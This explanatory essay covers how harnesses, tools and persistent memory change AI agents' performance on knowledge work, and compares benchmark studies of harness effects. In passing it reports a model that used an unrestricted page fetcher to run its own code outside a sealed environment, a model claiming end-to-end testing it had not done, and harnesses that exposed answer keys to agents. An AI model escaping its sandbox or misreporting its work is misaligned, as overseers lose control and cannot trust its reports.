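# Can AI agents with tools, memory and custom software replace knowledge workers where a bare model cannot?

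## What does an AI agent have that a bare model lacks?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it open files, run calculations, search the web, send messages, and read the results before choosing its next step. Well-known agents include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write software, and Manus, which does general research and data analysis. Developers now also test agents on knowledge work, the paid work of accountants, analysts, lawyers, programmers and others who produce information.

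Whether agents can replace people in such work depends partly on the model and partly on the software around it. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus its surrounding software and attribute its performance to the combination. The same model can fail at an office task in one setup and finish it in another, so a claim that AI can't do some job is hard to assess without knowing what software the model had.

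### From bare model to agent

A bare model receives a prompt and returns text, with no tools and nothing kept between conversations. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a model as a function from a context to an output. The context is everything the model is given at that moment, including instructions, the user's question and any attached documents or images. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls such a model "stateless". A chat product seems to remember the previous question because the program behind it sends the earlier exchange again with the new one. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are still bare models because the working is only more text.

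The simplest agent is a loop. A programmer gives the model a list of tools, each an operation with a name, a description and some inputs, such as reading a file, running Python code or searching the web. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model reads the result and writes either another request or a final answer, which ends the loop. The model itself only produces text. A tool call is a proposal, as Guo and colleagues point out, and its reliability depends on the program that validates it, runs it and returns the outcome.

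The loop dates from October 2022, when Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published ReAct. They prompted a model to alternate between written thoughts and actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page. In February 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published Toolformer, a model trained to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into its own text. They trained it only on calls that made the following words easier to predict. Developers of current agents both train models to use tools and prompt them to do so.

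A harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is all the software around a model that supplies instructions, tools, context, memory and stopping rules. Strictly, even a simple loop has a small harness, but writers disagree about where the boundary lies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, count everything around the loop as harness, whereas Guo and colleagues include the loop itself. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classes a system without a loop as a generator, not an agent. It also treats context management as part of the core, because tool outputs pile up over a task of several steps and compete for limited space. The definition matters mainly when someone reports that a harness added ten points to a score, because readers need to know what was removed to get the lower score.

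Schmid's *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* compares an agent to a computer in which the model is the processor, the context window (the limited amount of text the model can take in at once) is the working memory, and the harness is the operating system.

An agent can also have custom tooling and persistent resources, which go beyond what a general-purpose product contains. Custom tooling is software or written procedures made for one job or one firm, whether by people or by the agent itself. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) emphasises the agent's own contributions, since the programs it writes can adapt its working environment to the task. Persistent resources are the files, notes, accounts, money and running computers that an agent keeps from one session to the next. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) counts persistent memory, reusable skills and executable routines among the external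 systems that make up a harness. The two categories overlap, since a script that an agent writes for a job is custom tooling and is also a persistent resource if the agent keeps it for later sessions.

### One monthly report in four setups

Suppose a marketing department had a budget of $400,000 for October and spent $448,000. Every month an analyst writes two pages explaining the difference, and has to investigate to find the causes. In October, a supplier billed a whole year's software licence at once, which put software $30,000 over budget; freelancers who covered a vacancy cost an unplanned $22,000; and travel came in $4,000 under budget.

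Given only a request for a monthly budget report, a bare model can produce a template, ask for the numbers, or make them up. If an analyst pastes in the budget and the month's totals by category, the model can calculate the differences and clearly describe a $30,000 overrun on software. It can't find out why the overrun happened, because the invoice for the annual licence is on a server it can't access. If it offers a plausible guess, such as new staff needing more licences, a reader can't tell from the text that it isn't a finding. The model has saved the analyst some of the writing, which was probably not the slow part, but the analyst still has to find the invoice, check the sums, put the text into the firm's format and send it.

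The same model could instead run in a simple loop with two tools, one that reads files in a shared folder and one that runs code. The model lists the folder, opens the budget, loads the ledger (the record of every transaction) and computes the differences with a short script. The script shows that software is over budget, so the model searches the invoices for the supplier's name and finds the words "annual subscription", which gives it evidence for its explanation. The loop is fragile, though. If the model prints all 9,000 rows of the ledger, they fill the context and crowd out the instructions. If the folder holds both the original budget and a September revision, nothing forces the model to choose between them. A command that never returns can stall the run, and the run ends when the model gives a final answer, even if it is wrong.

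*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which tests agents on professional workflows, describes a full harness engineered to deal with these problems. The harness first builds the model's instructions from modules: an identity, memory saved from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the machine, rules of behaviour, and skills for particular fields. It then repeatedly assembles the context, calls the model, determines whether the output is a finished delivery or a tool request, collects any tool result, and checks whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold. If it has, the harness condenses the history before the next call. The tools cover files, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web search, and subagents, which are separate agents that take on part of the work.

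Guo and colleagues divide a harness into six parts, and each has something to do in the October report.

| Part of the harness | General function | In the monthly report |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns raw signals into something the model can read | Converts spreadsheets and scanned invoices to text |
| Context manager | Selects what enters the context, and when | Keeps the instructions and category totals, leaves out the 9,000 rows |
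| Control loop | Schedules steps, retries and stopping | Tries the accounting system again after a timeout |
| Action interface | Turns the model's requests into operations | Runs the query and writes the document |
| State and artifact store | Keeps plans, logs, drafts and products | Saves the half-finished draft, so that a crash costs minutes |
| Verification and governance | Checks, restricts and repairs the work | Rejects a draft whose causes do not add up to $48,000; asks a person before emailing it |

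Builders disagree about how far that last part should go. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leaves reasoning entirely to the model, and its harness does not second-guess the model's outputs. *What makes a harness a harness* includes a verifier so that the system need not rely on the model's own report that it has finished. A verifier is easy to justify for a report whose figures must add up, because three lines of code can send back a draft that accounts for only $41,000.

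If this agent has saved nothing, in November it has to work out again that account 6120 covers freelancers, that the September revision is the valid budget, and that the finance director ignores differences below $5,000. Custom tooling and saved files remove this repetition. After October, the agent or the analyst saves a tested script that matches the ledger to the budget, a page of procedure, the list of account codes, and a note that the software licence runs for twelve months. The agent can then also explain that software spending looks low in November because October carried the whole year's bill, which nobody could conclude from the November files alone.

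Saved material also brings new ways to fail. A mistake in the script recurs every month, and people stop checking routines. Notes become outdated when the firm renumbers its accounts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* observes that storing past experience does not by itself show which parts matter to the current task. Sometimes the agent doesn't check its memory at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes a case in which the model risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution.

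### Acting, reading and checking

The agent in the example has three advantages over a bare model. It can take actions, such as saving a file in the right folder or sending a message to the right inbox. It can read information that wasn't in the prompt, such as the invoice. And it can check its results by running a calculation, comparing totals, or looking at the finished page. *Code as Agent Harness* describes careful checking as a cycle in which a plan specifies what should change, the agent makes the change in a restricted environment, and automatic tests or a human reviewer determine whether to accept, revise, escalate or undo it.

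Some developers publish scores for the same model on the same questions with and without tools, which roughly shows how much the tools help. The best-known test used this way is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects and is hard even for specialists. R&D World (2026) collected scores for four 2026 models from the developers' own documents, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds scores for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

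| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

Differences of a point mean little, since Anthropic's September document gives 57.8% and 63.8% for Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 also dates from September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the upgrade that followed in November.

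Fable 5.1's tools were web search, a page fetcher and code execution. Anthropic did not use context compaction, so the test comes close to a clean comparison of a bare model with a simple loop. The company blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if a review confirmed that the model had retrieved it from such a source. It also restricted the page fetcher to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In internal testing, a model with a less restricted fetcher could send its own code through public web services and run it outside the sealed environment.

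The gain on this exam mostly shrinks as the bare model gets better, probably because a stronger model has already learned more of what a weaker one must look up. Other results in the same document suggest that tools will not always matter less as models improve. On Chartography, a set of 100 tasks that involve reading specialised charts such as wind roses and survival curves, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with an image-cropping tool and a place to run code. The chart was in the prompt both times, so the tools added no new facts, but they let the model enlarge and analyse the chart. On BenchCAD, a model must write code that recreates a mechanical part from pictures. Tools raised the overlap between the model's part and the correct one from 0.437 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. Anthropic connects its models' strength on this task with tools that let them check their intermediate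 results.

Tools help little when a model already has the information it needs and a way to check its work. On ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with a single final answer, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them. GDP.pdf consists of 100 real requests, with documents, from professional work in finance, law, healthcare and other fields. Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of its grading criteria without tools and 85.1% with them, while tools raised Fable 5's score by 4.4 points and Opus 5's by 2.1. The Fable 5.1 result deserves some weight because GDP.pdf is the closest of these tests to the monthly report. However, GDP.pdf gives the model the right documents, and finding them is most of the work in the monthly report.

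None of these question-and-answer tests measures what an agent gains from being able to act, so they understate the difference between an agent and a bare model in an office. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks on a live desktop computer, and Anthropic gives no score without tools because a bare model cannot attempt them. Fable 5.1 could attempt the tasks with tools but often failed to finish them. It earned 77.9% of the available credit for partial progress, but completed every checkpoint in only 41.7% of tasks.

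### How errors add up over a long task

A gap of that kind is what one should expect when many steps all have to go right. Suppose the monthly report takes 50 steps, and each step carries a 2% chance of an error that ruins the report. The chance that all 50 steps go well is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs four errors in five. The chance of a fatal error per step falls to a fifth of 2%, or 0.4%, and the chance of a good report becomes

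0.996^50 ≈ 0.82.

If an agent has an error rate *p* per step and repairs a share *c* of its errors, its chance of completing *n* steps successfully is (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))^*n*. At an error rate of 2% per step, repairing 80% of errors raises the length of task at which half of all attempts fail from about 34 steps to about 173. A model that made a fifth as many errors would do equally well without checking. The gain from repairing errors is much of the reason why builders of harnesses spend so much effort on verification.

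A repair rate of four in five is a reasonable assumption for errors that leave a visible trace, such as a failed command. Li and colleagues examined ten pairs of runs on hard command-line tasks. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task in two different harnesses. They found 192 points at which something visibly failed and the agent could respond. In 133 of these the model diagnosed the problem or wrote a targeted fix, and it resolved 116 of the 133, or 87%. These figures don't cover errors that leave no visible trace, such as opening the wrong budget file.

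The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent. An error at one step must not make an error at the next more likely, every report must carry the same risk, and checks must miss errors at random. Real errors violate all three assumptions. OpenHands, one of the harnesses in the study by Li and colleagues, stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 kept issuing an edit command without the required text. In those 48 runs, the chance of an error on the next step was close to 100%, regardless of the average across all runs. Schmid worries that models gradually drift from their instructions after about fifty steps. He gives no measurements, but if he is right, the risk per step rises as the work goes on, and the formula overstates success on long tasks.

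Difficulty also clusters by task. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research, a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Suppose that half of all monthly reports carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 4% risk at each step. The average risk is still 2% per step, but the success rate rises from 36% to 56%, because the easy half always succeeds and the hard half succeeds 13% of the time. Retrying becomes much less useful. With independent errors, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one good report from 36% to 60%. In the mixed case, it raises the chance only from 56% to 62%, because the reports that failed are all hard ones and most will fail again.

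Checks can share the mistake they are meant to catch, which is probably the most serious problem for office work. If an agent mistakes the original budget for the revised one, its causes will add up exactly, but to the wrong total, so its repair rate for that error is zero. Li and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came at the end, when an agent took its own check as proof that it had finished the task. Sometimes the agent skips the check altogether. Anthropic lists as a shortcoming of Mythos 5 an occasion when the model reported testing its work from end to end but had not done so. A check is most useful when it draws on something outside the agent's own reading of the task, such as the accounting system's total, a test that someone else wrote, or a colleague who remembers the September revision. The figures of 36% and 82% are best read as an illustration of how much repair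 can matter, not as a forecast for any particular agent.

### What "replace" can mean

Even if an agent got the report right every month, people could disagree about whether it could replace the analyst, because they use "replace" to mean quite different things. In the weakest sense, an agent replaces a person at a task. For example, it writes the October report and the finance director accepts it.

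Saying that an agent can complete a commissioned project is a larger claim. A client might pay a freelancer to prepare a small company's annual budget, with spreadsheets, charts and a presentation, and the agent's files would have to satisfy that client just as well. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects of this sort, measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

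The strongest claim is that an agent makes the job unnecessary. But an analyst who writes a report also phones the head of marketing about a vacancy, argues over next year's figures, notices that a supplier has billed twice, and answers to the auditors for the numbers. An agent's success at writing the report therefore doesn't determine whether the employer will cut the post or ask the same analyst to cover three departments.

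Developers' own accounts show how much these meanings can differ. In its launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes an example in which Mythos 5, using protein design and bioinformatics tools without human help, matched or beat skilled human operators. In the system card for the same model, Anthropic puts it well below the company's human engineers in AI research and development. The statements don't conflict, because they concern different occupations, but anyone who read only the first would get a very different idea of what the model could replace.

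### Three comparisons

The monthly report went through four setups, so there are three comparisons between consecutive setups, each with its own evidence. It is easy to credit one addition with the effect of another.

Comparing a bare model with a simple loop shows what, if anything, tools and feedback add. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam allow this comparison, but they combine web search with code execution, so we can't tell how much of Fable 5.1's four points came from each.

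A comparison of a simple loop with a full harness should use the same model and, as far as possible, the same basic tools, so that it measures what context management, retries and verification contribute. Their contribution may depend on the model, since the ranking of models reversed when Li and colleagues changed the harness. It may also change over time. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models needed an elaborate helper harness to play Pokémon, but Fable 5 completed the game with vision alone.

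The remaining comparison is between a general harness and one with custom tooling and persistent resources. In an office, this is roughly the difference between a capable temp on the first morning and the same person after some months with the firm's files. The difference is easy to overlook because tests of general harnesses often leave out such additions on purpose. Li and colleagues wanted to compare existing harnesses, so they sensibly added no skills, memory or custom prompts beyond each harness's defaults. Their scores therefore don't measure what an agent would gain from a firm's own scripts and records.

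## How much does a full harness add to a simple loop?

Claude Code and Codex run the same loop as the simplest agent, but their developers have added software meant to keep long jobs on track. Researchers measure how much such software helps by giving one model the same tasks in two harnesses. The difference in score is the harness effect. Published estimates range from roughly zero to 48 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from what the researchers chose to compare.

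### What the extra software does

Most of the additions deal with either the limited context or errors. With a planning list, the model writes down the steps of a job and ticks them off, so the plan stays in view as tool results accumulate. Subagents keep those results out of the main context. In Claude Code, the main agent can hand a search through a large code base to a subagent, which reads the files in its own context and sends back an answer.

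Context compaction shortens the history when it grows too long. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, a harness called openJiuwen condensed 1,450 messages into three, cutting about 834,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 7,800. The summary kept the location of the output file, the scores so far, the alternatives that the model had rejected, and the point at which to resume. openJiuwen compacted the history in only this one of 63 command-line tasks, so a model with a large context window may rarely need the feature. But in *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) varied only how a harness shortened old tool results and reacted to stalled work, and found a large effect when context space was tight.

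Compaction can also remove tool results before the model sees them. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot harness, and in 38 of them compaction notices had replaced unseen tool results. One agent kept rereading small pieces of a program and did not start writing the fix until its 46th request.

A model makes fewer errors when it changes files with an editing tool. With only a command line, a model changes a file by writing a command that rewrites it, and a misplaced quotation mark can ruin the result. An editing tool takes the file name, the old text and the new text as separate inputs, and returns an error if the old text isn't in the file.

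Retries and time limits help an agent recover when something fails or hangs. In one of the clearest cases that Li and colleagues describe, a time limit determined whether the agent finished. The model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In two harnesses, openJiuwen and Pi, it started an image editor without the command to quit. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so the agent waited until the 40 minutes for the task ran out. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out that the quit command was missing, found that the editor had already saved the image, checked it, and finished the task 11 minutes after starting.

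Developers disagree about how many features an agent needs. Pi gives the model four tools, Claude Code 21 and DeepSeek Harness 26. GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of hard command-line tasks with Pi and 52.4% with DeepSeek Harness, and the Pi runs cost less than a quarter as much.

### Tests that found small effects

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, usually tests models in two plain harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the simple loop. In Triframe, before every action, one subagent advises on strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The program then executes only the top-rated one. Sceptics suspected that METR was underrating models by not using Claude Code and Codex, whose developers tuned them for their own models.

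In February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared their time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing) with its earlier results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To see how much the results depended on luck, METR used a bootstrap, which means it repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated both time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither looked better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

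These percentages show how often one harness came out ahead, but not by how much. A figure near 50% could mean that the two harnesses are equally good or that the test was too noisy to tell them apart. METR concludes only that the choice of harness doesn't make a huge difference. Only the Opus 4.5 result compares a simple loop with a full harness, because Triframe is more complex than Codex.

METR looked for problems that might have lowered the commercial products' results. Opus 4.5 could use 8 million tokens in either harness, and when METR raised the limit to 32 million in Claude Code, its time horizon barely changed. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 intended for Codex, and it describes its own connections to both products as rough. The tests also differed somewhat from the products' normal use, in which a user checks the work now and then. GPT-5 in Codex often ended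 a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last item on its four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

A later coding study used newer models and many more runs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) gave 642 software-repair tasks to three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. One harness they tested, mini-swe-agent, is close to a simple loop. It gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Two others, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the number solved out of the 51 hardest in brackets.

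| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

The single-tool harness stayed within two points of OpenCode for all three models. Dan and colleagues calculated that the task explained 32% of the variation between success and failure, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. I would not read too much into the 0.3%, because a model that solves 96% of tasks has little left to gain. The model's share is small for the same reason.

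On the 51 hardest tasks, where scores had more room to differ, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 percentage points, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every harness.

Token use varies much more between harnesses than success rates do. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, for 300 trials in all. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, a solved task took 28,000 tokens in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode. Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may account for part of the gap.

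The study used only 50 tasks, so each is worth two percentage points, and it could easily miss a real difference of five. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions and the same written playbook, which removed some of the usual differences between them. The harnesses still failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands more often submitted wrong work or ran out of turns, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. An employer might care more about how a harness fails than about a few points of success rate, because a wrong report that looks finished is harder to catch than a missing one.

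Tests of office work have also found small effects. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 typical junior investment banking jobs, such as building a valuation in Excel or preparing slides for a client. The average job took bankers five hours. An automatic grader checks each result against about 150 weighted criteria. Across three harnesses (OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose), Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. Repeat runs with the same model and harness had a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points, so the differences for Opus 4.6 are noise. Running time varied more. GPT-5.2 took 16 minutes per job in OpenCode and almost 30 in OpenHands.

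*Does the Harness Matter?* (Huang and Sun, 2026) compares the effects of changing the model and changing the harness on Agents' Last Exam. Scores varied by 18.0 points between models in the same harness, OpenClaw, and by 5 to 6 points between harnesses using the same model. Huang and Sun then removed the OpenClaw features meant for a long-term personal assistant, leaving a small harness called ALE-Claw. It scored in the same range with 44% fewer input tokens and 60% less time.

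The ratio of 18 to 5 depends on which models and harnesses were tested, since adding one very weak model would widen the 18-point range. Five points is also a large difference on a test this hard. The best pairing in *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 24.0% of tasks, so a harness that scored five or six points lower completed a fifth to a quarter fewer tasks. A model doesn't always do better in its own company's harness. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 15.1% in OpenClaw.

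### Tests that found large effects

Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, collected 64 pairs of published results with the same model and benchmark but different harnesses. The median gap in score was 15.6 points, and 70% of the pairs differed by at least 10 points. The largest gap was for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on a short version of the coding test SWE-bench Verified. It solved 6% of the problems in HAL Generalist, an all-purpose agent, and 54% in SWE-Agent, a harness for software repair. Of the 64 pairs, 36 compared a specialised harness with a generic one, and the specialised harness scored higher in 34 of them.

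In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled experiment with preregistered predictions. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models on 139 of these questions, with three attempts per question in each of three harnesses. The first harness was ReAct. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

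On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two elaborate harnesses. GPT-5.5, which had no such crashes, varied by only 4 to 6 points across harnesses.

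The harness also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) describes a model that scored 7.8% in one harness and 38.3% in another, and links the difference to the code that feeds the model its observations and keeps or discards its history. In the Strands Agents setup, which reached 99.95%, a program writes the results of each move to a log outside the context, and the agent retrieves only the parts it needs. Such a log helps a great deal on these puzzles because a player can solve them only by learning from past moves, but the benefit on a spreadsheet might be much smaller.

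*Harness-Bench* is closer to ordinary work. Its 300 tasks include cleaning sales data, reviewing expense claims and repairing software. Yao and colleagues ran them with ten models and seven harnesses. On the 274 tasks without images or other media, nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

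Li and colleagues found a similarly large gap for a much stronger model. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands and 30% in Pi.

### Why the results disagree

Few of these studies compare a simple loop with a full harness. Most compare full harnesses with each other, which doesn't show how much a full harness adds to a simple loop.

| Study | Kind of work | Includes something close to a simple loop? | Harness effect for one model (points) |
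|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mostly software | Yes, for Opus 4.5 | None detected |
| Dan and colleagues | Software repair | Yes | 0.9 to 7.5 |
| Vats and Golev | Command line | No | 0 to 8 |
| Lau and colleagues | Investment banking | No | 0.3 to 2.2 |
| Huang and Sun | Professional work in many industries | Yes, ALE-Claw | 5 to 6 |
| Yao and colleagues | Office work and software | No | 5.0 to 9.5, and 39.2 for one model |
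| Li and colleagues | Hard command-line tasks | Yes, Pi | 6 to 27 |
| Starace | Research questions | Yes, with different tools | 3 to 28 |
| Donahue | Nine benchmarks | Varies | Median 15.6, maximum 48 |

Faulty or ill-suited harnesses are probably the main reason for the disagreement. In Donahue's collection, Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, but 42.2% in an agent called CORE-Agent. On another test, the model did not do detectably better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop. The tests differ, but much of the 36-point gap on CORE-Bench Hard could be due to weaknesses in CORE-Agent. Donahue also classifies CORE-Agent inconsistently, as specialised in one comparison and generic in another.

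Sometimes a low score reflects only a fault in the setup around the harness. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the OpenClaw harness, running the same model, solved 19.1% of coding tasks with a minimal adapter between the agent and the test, and 73.4% with a full one. Dan and colleagues found that Pi and OpenCode would not install on some of their test machines, so they repaired the machines before they began. Otherwise, the failed installations would have looked like a harness effect.

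*Harness-Bench* allows a rough check of this explanation, because one of its seven harnesses, Nanobot, did worst with most models. For the three GPT-5.6 models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 6.6 points with Nanobot and 2.6 to 3.3 without it. The large gap for Qwen3.8-27B also has an identifiable cause. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, nearly always to read a file. It made no such mistake in OpenCode, which has a file-reading tool. Other models in Goose read the files through the command line.

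A harness can also score too high. Huang and Sun cite an audit that found some harnesses had given agents access to answer keys or to the files used to grade them. When the auditors replaced ForgeCode's tainted runs with clean runs of the same model, the harness's success rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%.

In the GAIA experiment, the harnesses had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. ReAct agents made 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions and the others made 9 and 6, as expected if browsing takes several steps where a search takes one. Starace acknowledges the problem and notes that only the two elaborate harnesses, which had identical tools, allow a clean comparison of structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% and 86.0% with those two on the harder questions, so the structure of the loop can matter by itself. With Opus 4.7,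 however, both harnesses beat ReAct by almost the same margin, and much of the 28-point gain may come from the search tool.

Another possible explanation is that weak models need more help. Across the ten models in *Harness-Bench*, those with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). Very small models seem to depend on the harness for almost everything. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) built a harness for models that run on a laptop. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with about two billion parameters scored 0.82 with this harness and 0.27 with the best of three rivals. With the rivals, the agents mostly gave up, and 53 of 54 runs stopped within two minutes although they had at least ninety. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. They have better evidence from tasks that played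 no part in the design, where the score fell by 0.15 when they switched off most of the checks that stop an agent from declaring unfinished work complete.

But strong models can gain a lot too, as Opus 5 did on Terminal-Bench 4. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but the data contradicted this. With crashed runs left out, the gap on the easier questions shrank with ability, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. The gap on the harder questions showed no such trend, at 26, 22 and 28 points for the same three models.

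These findings are consistent with each other if the effect of a harness depends on how strong the model is relative to the task. A harness can change the outcome only on tasks that the model sometimes completes. Opus 4.7 answers most of the easier GAIA questions in any harness, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fails at least 90% of Terminal-Bench 4 in all of them, so neither score can vary much between harnesses. If this is right, the harness will matter less for today's routine tasks as models improve, but it will still matter for harder tasks that those models only sometimes complete.

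Unequal budgets explain less than one might expect, because the lower-scoring harness often used more. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much per task as OpenClaw but earned full credit 24.8% of the time, compared with 31.0% for OpenClaw. ReAct took the most time and tokens in Starace's experiment. A run can still run out of time when the harness wastes it, as with the image editor. Li and colleagues counted 34 runs in which Pi waited for a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, which helps explain why it did well there.

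Finally, the selection of published results exaggerates the gap between harnesses. For the SWE-bench leaderboards, Donahue compared each model's lowest-scoring and highest-scoring entries, but a firm choosing between two respectable products faces a much smaller gap. Small tests exaggerate gaps further. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks. If an agent had an even chance on each task, independently of the others, its score would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and two equally good harnesses would differ by about 8 points on average. Real scores vary less, because some tasks are easy for every agent and others are too hard for any. Chance can't explain 34 wins out of 36, but it can inflate the typical gap.

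Yao and colleagues ran the most useful test of choosing a harness to suit the model. They used some of their tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then used the remaining tasks to compare those picks with one good harness for all the models. The average score changed by no more than 0.14 points in either direction, and the share of tasks with full credit rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points. A firm with a decent general harness should probably expect a similar improvement from looking for a better one, unless its present harness has a fault that affects its particular model.

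### From coding to office work

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where an agent gets unusually good feedback. Code that doesn't run produces an error message, and many projects come with tests. A harness can return these results to the model and let it try again, but it gets no error message when a report is incomplete. In a *Harness-Bench* task on applying a company's expenses policy, 64 of 70 pairings of model and harness reached the right main decisions, but 21 of those 64 left out a clause on missing receipts that they should have cited.

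In another task, an agent had to collect documents from participants. One participant had sent a revised CV along with a declaration that was still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna in the harness Hermes downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. It then checked the files it had saved and found nothing wrong. The register, the archive and the reminder were consistent with one another, and no operation had failed, so a retry or a time limit would not have helped.

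Developers have also put much of their effort into tools for code, and a tool that replaces a line in a program doesn't help with a slide whose text runs off the edge. Office work might therefore gain more from a harness with suitable tools than coding does, and two small comparisons hint at this. On the 26 *Harness-Bench* tasks with images or other media, Kimi K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, though 26 tasks are too few to rely on. On a set of professional tasks, Li and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 12 points higher in openJiuwen than in Pi on business and finance, which had only 12 tasks, and 2 points lower on computing and mathematics.

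Average scores on office work can also hide differences between harnesses. On *Harness-Bench*, GLM-5.3 averaged 68.6 in Codex and 70.3 in OpenCode, but it earned full credit on 22.3% of tasks in Codex and 35.8% in OpenCode. Lau and colleagues compared harnesses only by average score, so the near-identical results on *BankerToolBench* may hide a difference in how many jobs the agents finished properly.

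### The missing bare model

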